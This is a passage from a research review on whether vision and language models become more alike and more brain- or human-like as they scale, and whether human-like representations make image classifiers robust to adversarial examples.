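These studies found that making networks robust also made them more alike. They do not show that networks that become more alike for other reasons, such as size or broader training, also become robust. Ordinary networks might converge on a representation that includes non-robust features, while adversarially trained networks converge on one without those features.

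Robust networks are each harder to attack than ordinary ones, but their convergence also makes an attack that defeats one more likely to work on the rest. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) found that different adversarially trained networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image, so an attack that disrupts those parts in one network tends to work on the others. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found that robust classifiers were sensitive to attack in similar regions of the image, while pairs that included an ordinary classifier showed almost no such similarity. Among the robust classifiers, attacks made with plain projected gradient descent transferred about as well as those made with a method designed for transfer. Mądry and colleagues' early transfer results fit this pattern, since the adversarially trained copy of their network was the better source of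 attacks.

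## Whether representations become more human-like with scale

Models could converge on a representation that people do not share. Anyone who expects robustness to follow from human-like concepts therefore needs evidence that larger and more capable models become more like people, not just more like each other. Researchers measure this in at least four ways, and a model can become more human-like on one measure and less so on another as it grows.

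### Four yardsticks

One measure is how well a model predicts brain recordings. Researchers show the same images to a model and to a person or monkey, and record the brain's responses. They fit a linear regression that predicts each neuron's response from the model's activations, then test it on images left out of the fit. Because recordings are noisy, they usually divide the resulting correlation by the highest correlation the noise allows. For example, a regression that reaches 0.4 when the noise allows at most 0.8 scores 0.5.

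Researchers can also compare a model with people's similarity judgments. People might see three objects and pick the odd one out, or rate how much worse a distorted photograph looks than the original. For the model, researchers measure the distance between its activations for two images. The score is the correlation, usually a rank correlation, between the model's distances and the human ones. Doing this for every pair in a set of images is called representational similarity analysis. The method also works for brain recordings and, unlike regression, doesn't fit any parameters to the human data.

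Errors provide another comparison. Two observers who are both usually right will agree on most images even if they have nothing else in common, so error consistency removes the agreement that chance would produce:

error consistency = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

A person and a model agree on an image when both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80% of the time, they would agree by chance on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68 of images. If they actually agree on 0.76 of images, their error consistency is (0.76 − 0.68)/(1 − 0.68) = 0.25.

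The remaining measure is whether a model uses the same image features as people. One method correlates maps of the regions that people consider important, such as the ClickMe maps, with maps of the pixels that most affect the model's answer. Another uses pictures in which shape and texture conflict, such as a cat's outline filled with elephant skin. People almost always classify these pictures by shape. Shape bias is the share of answers that match the shape, out of all those that match either the shape or the texture.

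### Agreement in errors

*Beyond accuracy* (2020) found that convolutional networks made errors much like one another's, but that their error consistency with people was little above zero, whatever their design.

Larger training sets made models more human-like, but only in some conditions. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested 90 people and 52 models on 17 sets of altered pictures. The models' training sets ranged from 1 million to about 1 billion images. People saw each picture for a fifth of a second and chose among 16 categories. The best models were at least as accurate as people on most of the 17 sets.

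On five image sets, including sketches, silhouettes and blurred photographs, more accurate models also made more human-like errors, and models trained on a lot of data did best. People were still more accurate than the models on these five sets. On the other 12, the best models were more accurate than people, but the errors of more accurate models were no more human-like and still differed greatly from people's.

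Factors other than the amount of data also affected how human-like a model's errors were. CLIP, which learned from 400 million captioned images, made the most human-like errors of the models trained on large datasets. Noisy Student learned from 300 million images and was more accurate than people overall, but its error consistency with them was poor. Geirhos and colleagues tried to copy CLIP's advantage by training an ordinary network on labels generated by CLIP, but the network became no better at handling altered pictures.

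There is evidence that two very different networks trained on the same data make similar errors, while two copies of one design trained on different data agree less. A possible explanation is that models exploit whatever shortcuts their training data offer. If so, adding more data of the same kind could make models more like each other without making them more like people.

### Use of the same image features

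For a time, it seemed that scale would give models a human-like shape bias. Geirhos and colleagues found that vision transformers relied on shape more than most standard convolutional networks did, though still less than people. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023) then reported that Google's new model, the largest vision transformer at the time, came closer to the human balance between shape and texture than existing models did.

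The trend did not continue in models that combine vision with language. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found no relation between shape bias and the size of a model's language component. The largest models did not have the highest shape bias, and GPT-4V, one of the most capable at the time, had one of the lowest. This is compatible with the Google team's result, because that team enlarged the vision component, while the later comparison mostly varied the language component. Together, the results suggest that a system can become much more capable overall without its vision becoming more human-like.

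Shape bias also measures only a choice between two cues in artificial pictures. Maps of important regions cover ordinary photographs, and on these the more accurate networks have become less like people. *Better artificial intelligence does not mean better models of biology* (Linsley, Feng and Serre, 2025) reports that agreement with the human ClickMe maps rose with accuracy until a network's maps accounted for about half of the variation in the human ones, then dropped steeply among networks that were more accurate still. These networks relied more on cues such as background textures and watermarks. An earlier study from the same group found that attacks on more accurate networks were also less concentrated on the parts of a picture that people use.

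Recent models that describe scenes in words show signs of the same difference. *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors in a Decade of Vision-Language AI* (2026) compared human descriptions with those of models from a ten-year period. Only one kind of error remained significant in the recent models, and it suggests that they sometimes base their descriptions on different regions of the image than people do.

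### Predicting activity in the visual cortex

In 2013, researchers found that networks trained to recognise objects responded to images much as neurons do in the inferotemporal cortex (IT), an area of the primate brain important for recognising objects. Networks that were better at the task also predicted the neurons' recorded responses better, so it seemed that progress in computer vision would also bring better models of the brain.

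According to Linsley and colleagues, greater accuracy stopped improving networks' predictions of IT responses once the networks reached about 70% accuracy on ImageNet and could predict about half of the variation in those responses. The best scores then fell as accuracy rose further. They found a similar reversal in a second set of recordings, from monkeys that looked at different parts of each picture. That comparison used several hundred public networks, of which 111 were about as accurate as people and four were more accurate. One of those four, EVA-02 from 2023, matched the neurons no better than MobileNetV3 from 2019.

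Among the less accurate networks, those with more training data predicted IT better, but none of the factors examined (the amount and variety of data, the number of parameters and the design) explained the differences among the more accurate ones. However, these networks differed in many ways at once, and the reported decline is in the best score at each level of accuracy, which a few networks can strongly affect.

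Gokce and Schrimpf (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Task-Optimized Models of the Primate Visual Ventral Stream*, used a more controlled design. They trained more than 600 networks so that they could vary size and data separately. They scored each one on recordings from four areas of the visual system, and on behaviour, by comparing the objects that the network confused with those that primates confuse. With C as the training computation in units of 10¹³ operations, the fitted curves were

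behaviour score = 1 − 1.4 × C^(−0.06)

brain score = 0.48 − 0.55 × C^(−0.16).

The formulas give these scores for three amounts of training:

| Operations | Behaviour | Brain |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁸ | 0.30 | 0.39 |
| 10²¹ | 0.54 | 0.45 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.69 | 0.47 |

Neural agreement has almost stopped rising at 0.48, while behavioural agreement keeps rising slowly towards 1. By the same formula, a behavioural score of 0.9 would take about 10³² operations, but Gokce and Schrimpf warn that the curves may not hold beyond the scales they tested.

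The behaviour score also closely followed the networks' accuracy on ordinary photographs. It may therefore partly measure skill at the task, which would help explain why it keeps rising even though Geirhos and colleagues found no improvement on 12 of their 17 sets. Error consistency, by contrast, is designed to remove agreement that comes from accuracy alone.

Adding data raised the combined brain and behaviour score more than adding parameters did. The best use of ten times as much computation was about five times as much data and twice as many parameters. Training on photographs of scenes helped less than training on a wide range of objects, and handwritten digits hardly helped. Scale therefore makes a network more brain-like only up to a point, and only if the training data resemble what brains see.

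The plateau appears across different ways of recording the brain. *Multimodal Scaling Laws for Task & Data-Optimized Models of Visual Cortex* (Gokce, Tang and Schrimpf, 2026) tested the same networks on eight datasets, and brain scores levelled off on all of them. The datasets included electrode recordings from monkeys and three kinds of human recording, namely functional MRI, which measures blood flow, and EEG and MEG, which measure electrical and magnetic signals outside the head. Larger public models not used to fit the curves followed the same trends. DINOv2, DINOv3 and CLIP reached similar scores despite large differences in size and training data.

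It is less clear whether scores level off or fall. The curves fitted in both scaling studies can flatten but cannot turn downwards, so a small decline would look like a plateau. But the larger public models stayed near those curves, so a plateau is the safer conclusion. Even a plateau undermines the hope that scaling current methods further will make vision models much more brain-like.

The height of the plateau is partly due to a shortage of brain data. When Gokce and colleagues used more images and recordings to fit the regression, scores rose steadily, and for four of the datasets the fitted curve approached a perfect score. A model can therefore contain the relevant information and still score low because the regression had too few examples. Training the networks themselves on brain recordings raised scores much less. The average score of a small vision transformer rose from 0.529 to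 0.535, while its ImageNet accuracy fell from 78.3% to 76.9%.

### A study that found continued improvement

Shen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) reached a more hopeful conclusion in *Alignment between Brains and AI*. They compared the activations of 594 vision models and 36 language models with functional MRI recordings of people looking at photographs, giving the language models captions of the same photographs. Models that performed better were more similar to the brain. Brain similarity had a correlation of 0.53 with accuracy for the vision models and 0.89 with test scores for the language models.

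For vision, the disagreement with the scaling studies is smaller than it looks. The correlation across all 594 models can be positive because similarity rises among weaker models, even if it has levelled off among the strongest. Shen and colleagues describe diminishing returns. A correlation of 0.53 also means that accuracy leaves about 72% of the variation in brain similarity unexplained.

Shen and colleagues also used a different measure, CKA, which tends to be higher by chance in wider layers. The language models ranged from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, and larger models usually have wider layers, so some of the trend with model size could come from width. Scores followed almost exactly the same pattern in every participant, with correlations between participants of at least 0.997 for language models. Shen and colleagues take this as a sign of universal principles, but a statistical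 effect of layer width would also be the same for every participant.

They also followed a few models through training and found that similarity to the brain rose before performance did. They suggest that brain-like representations may be a necessary step towards greater capability. This order also fits a simpler explanation, that networks first learn general regularities of images or text that brains also use, and then learn whatever else raises their scores, whether or not brains use it.

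### More dimensions, better predictions

Regression can also favor larger language models because they represent each word with more numbers. These numbers are the regression's predictors, and adding more can improve the fit to the brain data even if the added ones mean little.

Lin, Zhu and Schuler (2025), in *Vectors from Larger Language Models*, used language models to predict three sets of reading times and two sets of functional MRI recordings from people reading or listening. Across 25 trained models, larger ones predicted the data better on three of the five datasets, as earlier studies had found. Larger untrained Pythia models, whose weights are random, also predicted the data better on four of the datasets, whichever layer the researchers used.

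Even an untrained model's activations reflect simple facts about text, such as the length of a sentence and a word's position in it. Lin and colleagues cite a study in which these facts accounted for most of what an untrained GPT-2 model could predict. A regression can extract such facts more fully when the activations have more dimensions.

The useful measure is therefore how much better a trained model predicts than an untrained model of the same size. This difference shrank as models grew, and on most of the datasets it disappeared at a few billion parameters. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to large models, because training can add little when the untrained model already predicts much of the predictable variation. Another study that Lin and colleagues cite instead selected the same number of units from every model and found that size made no difference. Neither result supports the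 idea that larger language models process text more like humans do.

Many researchers still read the evidence more favourably. *Brain-Language Model Alignment* (López-Cardona, Idesis et al., 2025) reviews 25 functional MRI studies and concludes that they support the Platonic Representation Hypothesis. Several of the studies found that larger models predicted brain activity better, and in one the gain was proportional to the logarithm of model size. But the review also describes a study in which models trained on 100 million words, roughly what a child might hear, came close to the best scores for predicting brain activity. Training on billions of words improved the models' predictions of text without making them more brain-like. The studies consistently found that trained models share some structure with the brain, but whether they found that this shared structure grows with scale depends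 heavily on how they controlled for dimensionality.

### Whether brain scores can tell good models apart

Brain scores could also plateau because of limits in the test. *Only Brains Align with Brains* (Höfling, Tangemann and colleagues, 2026) compared 47 vision models with functional MRI recordings of ten people watching three-second videos. For most brain areas, several models scored about as well as the best one, although they differed in design, training data and purpose. With linear regression, the best models predicted a person's brain activity at least as well as another person's brain activity did in almost every area, so by that standard the test can no longer show that a new model is better.

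The standard is low because recordings from a single person are noisy. The average of the other nine people's recordings predicted the remaining person's considerably better. Representational similarity analysis also showed no such ceiling. So linear regression can no longer rank the best models, but these results do not mean that the models match the brain.

Höfling and colleagues propose a stricter test based on how brain areas relate to one another. Activity in V1, the first area of the cortex to process what the eyes see, resembles activity in neighbouring areas more than activity in distant ones. For each visual area, they measured how similar its activity in one person was to the activity of every visual area in another. These similarities make up the area's profile, which was nearly the same from person to person. A model that works like V1 should have V1's profile. A model that predicts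 every area equally well would score highly on V1 in the usual test but have the wrong profile.

No model matched the brain profiles as well as people matched each other. The V-JEPA 2 video models scored highest overall on the usual tests, but their profiles often matched poorly. Höfling and colleagues conclude that a model can predict a brain area well without working the way that area does. They think moderate brain scores may mostly reflect general regularities of the visual world that any good learner picks up. On this view, even a steady rise in brain scores would be weak evidence that models are acquiring human concepts.

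### Fine distortions and broad categories

Similarity judgments produce some of the sharpest conflicts, because they can concern anything from a faint blur to the difference between animals and vehicles.

*Do Vision Transformers See Like Humans?* (Hernández-Cámara, Jaén-Lorites and colleagues, 2025) found that larger vision transformers matched human perception of fine image distortions less well, and so did more accurate ones. It compared the models with human ratings of 25 photographs, each distorted in 24 ways at five strengths. A model matched people if its encoding of a photograph changed most for the distortions that people found most noticeable.

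Some training methods that usually raise accuracy made models less human-like, including showing a model the same images more often and using stronger data augmentation, which alters the training images at random. Using ten times as many different images made little difference if the total number of images seen stayed the same. Geirhos and colleagues and Gokce and Schrimpf found that more data brought models closer to people, but those studies measured object recognition rather than sensitivity to distortions. A classifier has to ignore many visible changes, such as a shift in colour, because they do not alter the label. Training it to ignore them more thoroughly can make it better at naming objects but worse at registering how different two pictures look to a person.

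Scale is not necessary for human-like representations of broad categories. In *Extremely Coarse Learning Objectives Induce Human-Aligned Representations in AI Vision Models*, Mehta and Bonner (2026) trained small networks on ImageNet but replaced its 1,000 labels with as few as two. They made the labels by splitting the images in half along each of the main directions in which an existing model's representations of them vary, so three splits give eight classes. They compared the networks with 4.7 million odd-one-out choices by about 12,000 people, covering 1,854 kinds of object.

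Networks trained on eight classes derived from CLIP matched these choices better than networks of the same design trained on the usual 1,000 classes, and better than every other model in the comparison, including CLIP itself and DINOv3. Networks trained with coarse labels on only 10,000 images, about 1% of the dataset, still matched the choices better than the 1,000-class networks. The results were similar for three larger designs. Networks trained on a few broad classes also matched recordings from higher areas of the visual cortex at least as well as the 1,000-class networks did.

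The small networks might have inherited human-like categories from CLIP through their labels, so Mehta and Bonner also made eight classes by hand from three distinctions: natural or artificial, small or large, and indoor or outdoor. Networks trained on these classes also matched human choices better than 1,000-class networks, though not quite as well as networks trained on the CLIP classes. Eight classes based on raw pixel values did not give this improvement, so the categories have to be meaningful.

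The test probably favours coarse labels. Three objects picked from 1,854 usually belong to different broad categories, so a model that separates animals, food and vehicles cleanly will often choose the same odd one out as a person. Training on coarse labels improved the match with people for 82% of the objects, but each object was compared with all the others, so the improvement could come mostly from the same broad distinctions. Mehta and Bonner acknowledge that people also recognise things in much finer detail, which a model cannot learn from eight categories.

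Even so, the experiment changed the labels while keeping the images, design and training procedure fixed, so it is better evidence about causes than a comparison of public models. The result also runs against Shah's expectation that broader training should lead to more human-like features, since a much simpler task produced a closer match to people than the broad training of CLIP and DINOv3.

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) tested that expectation on individual features extracted from six vision transformers. People saw examples of what activated each feature, then clicked where they thought it would respond in a new picture. On a scale where 50 is chance, the median score was 86 for a model trained only to label ImageNet pictures, and between 71 and 80 for DINOv2, DINOv3, CLIP and SigLIP, which had learned from far broader data. A model's performance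 on other tasks did not predict how understandable its features were.

Agreement with people about broad categories predicted how well people could understand a model's features, but agreement about fine visual differences did not. Both findings are tentative because they rest on only six models. The comparison may also favour the model trained on ImageNet, because Colin and colleagues used ImageNet pictures to extract the features and choose which to test. And people may understand features that they don't use themselves, so these scores are only indirect evidence of whether the models see as people do.

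## Whether human-like representations are robust ones

People are hard to fool, so a network that represents images as people do might be hard to fool too. Researchers have looked for this link by comparing public models, and by making networks more human-like and then attacking them. Others start with robust networks and test whether these are more human-like, which is a separate question because a network could be robust for reasons unrelated to human vision.

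### Comparing public models

*Alignment and Adversarial Robustness* (Hoak, Li and McDaniel, 2025) compared the human-likeness of 118 vision models with their accuracy on images attacked using AutoAttack. It measured human-likeness with Brain-Score, a public library of 106 benchmarks of three kinds. Neural benchmarks compare a model's activations with recordings from the visual cortex, behavioural ones compare its answers with people's, and engineering ones mostly measure accuracy on ordinary and distorted images. The average neural score explained at most 13% of the variation in accuracy on the attacked images, and the average behavioural score about 7%.

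Both figures fell in the final version of the study, which was published in January 2026 and covered 144 models and 105 benchmarks. The table gives the percentage of variation in robust accuracy that each average score explained at three perturbation budgets.

| Average score | 0.25/255 | 0.5/255 | 1/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural | 9.4 | 4.0 | 2.9 |
| Behavioural | 5.7 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| Engineering | 19.4 | 7.4 | 2.3 |

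None of the relationships was statistically significant at 1/255, which is only a quarter of the usual 4/255. Hoak and colleagues kept the budgets small because larger ones would have pushed many models' robust accuracy towards zero and hidden the differences between them. The engineering score did best at the smallest budget, partly because robust accuracy favours models that are accurate without an attack.

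The comparison also leaves out some of the models designed most directly to test whether brain-like vision is robust. These are seven VOneNets, whose first layers simulate the visual area V1. Earlier work reported that this design made networks more robust. AutoAttack could not run properly on the VOneNets because they alter or mask their gradients, and Hoak and colleagues suspect that the earlier work overestimated their robustness.

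### What the texture and shape benchmarks reward

Some individual benchmarks predicted robustness better than the averages did, particularly those concerned with texture and shape. The 2025 version concludes that the best predictors assess a "preference for texture information over shape", but this is close to the opposite of what several of them reward:

- One neural benchmark scores how well a model predicts the responses of neurons in V2, the second visual area, to natural textures. A model does well by responding to texture as the brain does, whether or not it prefers texture to shape.
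- The cue-conflict benchmarks use pictures whose shape and texture disagree, and a model scores well by answering with the shape.
- Another group uses silhouettes whose parts have been rearranged or distorted. People recognise these less well than networks do, and a model scores well by having the same difficulty.

The final version describes the pattern more clearly. The robust models tended to classify by shape and to process texture as the brain does.

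This pattern does not show that a preference for shape makes models robust. The sample included adversarially trained models, and *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* (2026) cites evidence that adversarial training increases reliance on shape. Hoak and colleagues also found that the most robust models had similar benchmark profiles, while those of vulnerable models varied widely. They infer that a particular kind of human-likeness leads to robustness, but a shared training method could also explain the similarity. With 105 benchmarks and three budgets, a few strong correlations could also arise by chance.

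### Training on brain recordings

Experiments that change a network's training give better evidence about causes. Dapello, Kar and colleagues (2023), in *Aligning Model and Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex Representations Improves Model-to-Human Behavioral Alignment*, trained networks to match recordings from the inferior temporal cortex of macaques. The networks became more robust and behaved more like people.

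A similar method, neural guidance, uses recordings from people. While a network learns to classify images, its second-to-last layer also learns to match the activity of one visual area. *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages* (Shao, Ren and colleagues, 2026) describes results for seven areas, from V1 to areas involved in recognising whole objects. The guided networks resisted projected gradient descent better than ordinary ones, and guidance from later areas helped more.

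Some control networks learned to match random signals, and others learned to match real brain responses to the wrong images. Neither group became as robust as the guided networks, so the benefit seems to come from information about each image in the brain responses, rather than from the added difficulty of a second task. The researchers trained five networks for each condition, so chance differences between training runs are a less likely explanation.

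Shao and colleagues then looked for the reason. A picture can be split into coarse patterns, such as the outline of an animal, and finer ones, such as fur. People recognise objects mainly from a narrow band of intermediate detail, with 28 to 56 light–dark cycles across the image. Among the guided and control networks, those that relied more on this band tended to be more robust, with a rank correlation of 0.98. The correlation between robustness and reliance on the coarsest patterns was 0.87.

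Yet when the researchers trained networks directly to rely on the intermediate band, robustness did not improve and sometimes fell. Training them to rely on coarse patterns improved robustness only modestly, although it changed that reliance far more than neural guidance had. Neither method made the networks' representations much more like the brain's. A property can therefore correlate almost perfectly with robustness without causing it, which is a reason for caution about the weaker correlations that Hoak and colleagues found.

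Brain recordings thus offer some of the best evidence that human-like representations bring robustness. But the networks studied had brain data as an extra training target, so the evidence does not show that ordinary training on more images would produce the helpful properties. The robustness they gained also does not suggest that the problem is solved.

### Training on human judgments

Human judgments can also serve as training data. With the neural harmonizer, which trains models using maps of the image regions people find important, attackers needed larger changes to fool a model. In *Aligning Machine and Human Visual Representations across Abstraction Levels* (2024), Muttenthaler, Greff and colleagues instead used people's choices of the odd one out among three objects. They adjusted one model to imitate these choices, used it to label a much larger set of image triplets, and trained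 other models on those labels.

When judging broad categories, the models chose the same odd one out as most people in 36% to 57% of cases before training with the method, and in 66% to 69% afterwards. They also became up to 9.5 percentage points more accurate on ImageNet-A, a set of photographs chosen because networks tend to misclassify them.

The "A" in ImageNet-A stands for "adversarial", but its photographs are unaltered. Nobody searched for changes that would fool these particular models, so the improvement is evidence of better performance on difficult natural images, not of better performance under attack.

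### A classifier inspired by human vision

Fort and Lakshminarayanan's defence copied features of biological vision instead of training on human data, and it seemed to pass a demanding test of human-likeness. When an attacker altered a blank image to make the classifier label it a cat, with no limit on the size of the changes, cat-like features appeared. Attacks on ordinary networks usually produce something closer to noise.

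This looked like evidence of robustness because adversarially trained networks often produce recognisable features in the same test, and because the attack's success suggested that the classifier's gradients were not masked. But Zhang and colleagues found severe masking. They checked the original evaluation by modifying the classifier so that every test image was certain to have an adversarial example nearby. The original attack found one only 60% of the time, and the stronger attack described earlier removed most of the defence's apparent robustness.

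An earlier defence, ME-Net, had also combined human-looking perturbations with low robustness. Zhang and colleagues conclude that robust networks often have interpretable gradients, but that interpretable gradients don't guarantee robustness. The defence kept more accuracy than an ordinary network, whose accuracy typically falls to about zero at this budget, so its design may have helped somewhat.

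### From robustness to human-likeness

Conversely, adversarial training makes some of a network's representations more like human ones. In *Adversarial Robustness as a Prior for Learned Representations*, Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) adjusted one image until a network encoded it almost exactly as it encoded another. The two images also looked alike to people when the network was adversarially trained, but could look completely different when it was trained in the ordinary way.

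Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) call such pairs model metamers, after colours that are physically different but look the same to a person. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, they showed people images that a model encoded much as it encoded a natural image, and asked them to name the object. People often failed, especially when the researchers had matched the images at a late layer. Metamers from adversarially trained models were easier to recognise, but Qian, Geisler and Wei (2025) note in *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* that robustness alone did not predict how recognisable they were. Other models also tended to fail on the metamers that people could not recognise, so many of the differences from human vision were specific to a single model.

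Brain recordings also provide some support. *Rethinking Brain Decoding with CLIP* reports that using an adversarially robust version of CLIP improved the mapping from people's brain activity to the model's representations, which made it easier to identify the picture a person had seen.

Qian and colleagues compared only the information that matters for a decision and got a less favourable result. Suppose the task is to separate cats from dogs. For each monkey or model, they found the direction in its representation that best separates the two classes, then placed every image along it. A dog that falls near the boundary looks somewhat cat-like to that observer. The decision variable correlation measures how similarly two observers order the images within each class and space them relative to one another.

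Because neurons are noisy, two observers with the same strategy could still have a low correlation. The researchers therefore split each observer's neurons or units into halves and calculated

corrected correlation = average correlation between observers / average correlation between an observer's own halves,

using geometric means. If halves from different observers correlate at 0.3 and halves from the same observer at 0.6, the corrected correlation is 0.5.

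They applied this to recordings from two macaques that had viewed 3,200 images of eight kinds of object:

| Comparison | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| One monkey with the other | 0.57 |
| Monkeys with 43 ordinary networks | 0.29 |
| Monkeys with 9 adversarially trained networks | 0.27 |
| Monkeys with 13 networks trained on larger datasets | 0.24 |
| Adversarially trained networks with each other | 0.69 |

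Adversarial training made the networks agree with one another more than the monkeys agreed with each other, but it brought the networks no closer to the monkeys. This fits the earlier evidence that robust networks converge, and suggests that they converge on a solution different from the brain's. The data come from only two monkeys, with about a hundred neurons from each, so the small drop from 0.29 to 0.27 means little, and the lack of any clear improvement is more informative.

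### Images that divide robust networks

An attacker can also search for disagreements between robust networks and people. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, did this indirectly by searching for images on which two adversarially trained ImageNet classifiers disagreed. They used an image generator and adjusted its inputs to minimise

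−log p₁(A | x) − log p₂(B | x),

where p₁ and p₂ are the probabilities that the two classifiers give to different classes A and B for image x. The sum is small only when one network is confident that the image shows, say, a lion and the other that it shows a golden retriever.

The researchers made 1,008 such images with four classifiers, and ten people judged each one. Each person's answer matched the majority choice of the other nine about 86% of the time. On images designed to make two classifiers disagree, each classifier agreed with people between 48.6% and 51.3% of the time. The classifiers agreed with people no more often on images that all ten people had classified the same way.

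That result is less damaging to the classifiers than it looks, because their average agreement with people had to be 50%. Two of them labelled each image differently, so every human answer matched one and contradicted the other. The result is still informative because no classifier stood out. In the researchers' simulations, a classifier that shared people's category boundaries could agree with them about 86% of the time, while its rivals did badly.

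Tests on 17 leading robust models that were not used to make the images avoid this limitation. These models agreed with individual people 67.3% of the time, while people agreed with one another 81.3% of the time. Models with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people more often, but all 17 ranked near the top of RobustBench and their range was limited. The comparison still somewhat favours people, because the researchers had searched for images that divide robust networks rather than human observers.

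Robustness seems to bring networks part of the way towards human vision. Reznik and colleagues cite a 2020 experiment on handwritten digits and small photographs, in which people usually agreed with the robust network when it and an ordinary one gave different answers. They argue that a gap remains because adversarial training controls a network's answers only within a small distance of natural images. Further away, the training does not push the network's boundary between lions and dogs towards where people would draw it.

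### How many images a network accepts as a cat

Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026), in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, measured how much of this distant territory a network assigns to each class. They started from random noise and adjusted it until the network was at least 90% confident that it showed, for example, a cat. After collecting many such images, they calculated how many independent directions the images varied in:

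dimension = (λ₁ + λ₂ + … )² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + … ),

where each λ is the variance along one direction. If all the variation were spread equally over three directions, the dimension would be 3.

CIFAR-10 images have 3,072 values. Photographs of a single class had a dimension of about 10 by this measure, while the images an ordinary network assigned to that class had a dimension of about 3,060. Nearly all of these images looked like noise. CLIP, which was trained more broadly, had the same problem. The images it matched to "a photo of a bedroom" varied in more than 135,000 of 150,528 possible dimensions, about as many as those it matched to a string of random letters.

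This offers a geometric explanation for adversarial examples. A set that extends in almost every direction passes close to almost every point, so a picture of a dog is never far from something the network would call a cat. In a simplified model with D = 3,072, the average squared distance between a random point and the set fell from about 500 to about 50 as the set's dimension rose from a few to the maximum.

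If the explanation is right, the images a network assigns to a class should vary in fewer dimensions when the network is more robust. Salvatore and colleagues found this pattern in 18 CIFAR-10 networks. In the most robust ones, the dimension was about 250. For a few classes it was even lower, and the search from noise produced recognisable horses, dogs and deer. So robustness and human-like representations appeared together, but only in the most robust networks and for some classes.

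Part of the trend may come from the 90% threshold. Robust networks are typically only 60% to 70% confident about photographs they label correctly, so the threshold excludes more of the images they would accept. The human figure is also too low, because it comes from ordinary photographs, but people can also recognise a cat in drawings, in odd colours or under heavy noise. Neither problem seems large enough to explain a gap between 10 and 3,060, but they make the gap between 10 and 250 harder to interpret.

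### How robust people are

Whether human-like networks would be robust also depends on how robust people are. *Adversarial Examples that Fool both Computer Vision and Time-Limited Humans* (Elsayed, Shankar et al., 2018) tested this with perturbations of up to 32/255 that fooled many networks at once. People saw each image for roughly 60 milliseconds and had to choose quickly between two classes. The perturbations shifted their choices towards the class the attacker wanted.

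That budget is eight times the usual 4/255, and people saw the images only briefly. Veerabadran and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, removed the time limit and used smaller perturbations. They showed people two altered versions of a picture and asked, for example, which looked more like a cat, even if the picture showed something else. People chose the version altered towards "cat" more often than chance, even when no pixel had changed by more than 2/255.

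The effect was small, and a slight preference in a forced choice is very different from mistaking a vase for a cat. The experiment shows that people are sensitive to some of the same patterns as networks, but it doesn't show that these patterns determine what people see.

Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) found much larger effects in *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*. Perturbations computed using ordinary networks hardly changed which object people reported seeing, but perturbations of the same size computed using adversarially trained networks often changed it and could steer people towards a chosen class. The budget limited the total length of the change, so it is not directly comparable with the per-pixel limit of 4/255.

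These images raise the same difficulty as the attacked CIFAR-10 pictures that no longer fit their labels. If most people see a bird in an altered picture of a dog, one could say that the attack fooled them or that the picture now shows a bird. Either way, human perception is less stable around natural images than the failure of ordinary attacks had suggested. The result is also evidence that robust networks share some human sensitivities, since the changes found by searching through a robust network affected what people saw.

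All three experiments used transferred attacks, because nobody can compute gradients through a person's brain. Transferred attacks can greatly understate vulnerability, as they did for Mądry and colleagues' robust network. Measurements of human robustness are therefore also upper bounds, and they do not settle the disagreement between Fort and FAR.AI about whether people have adversarial examples.

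Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022) came closest to a white-box attack on a brain in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological neural representations*. They used a model of the visual system to design small image changes that would alter the response of particular sites in a monkey's inferior temporal (IT) cortex, measured the effect and refined the changes. The sites were about as sensitive as the units of an adversarially trained network. The method gives only a lower bound on sensitivity, so a better search might find that the neurons are more sensitive.

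Perception can be robust even if individual neurons are fragile. The brain may combine the responses of many neurons so that their errors cancel, or correct a mistaken first impression as the eyes move. If so, a network that perfectly copied the responses of IT neurons might be no more robust than adversarially trained networks already are, because it would not copy what the rest of the brain does with those responses.
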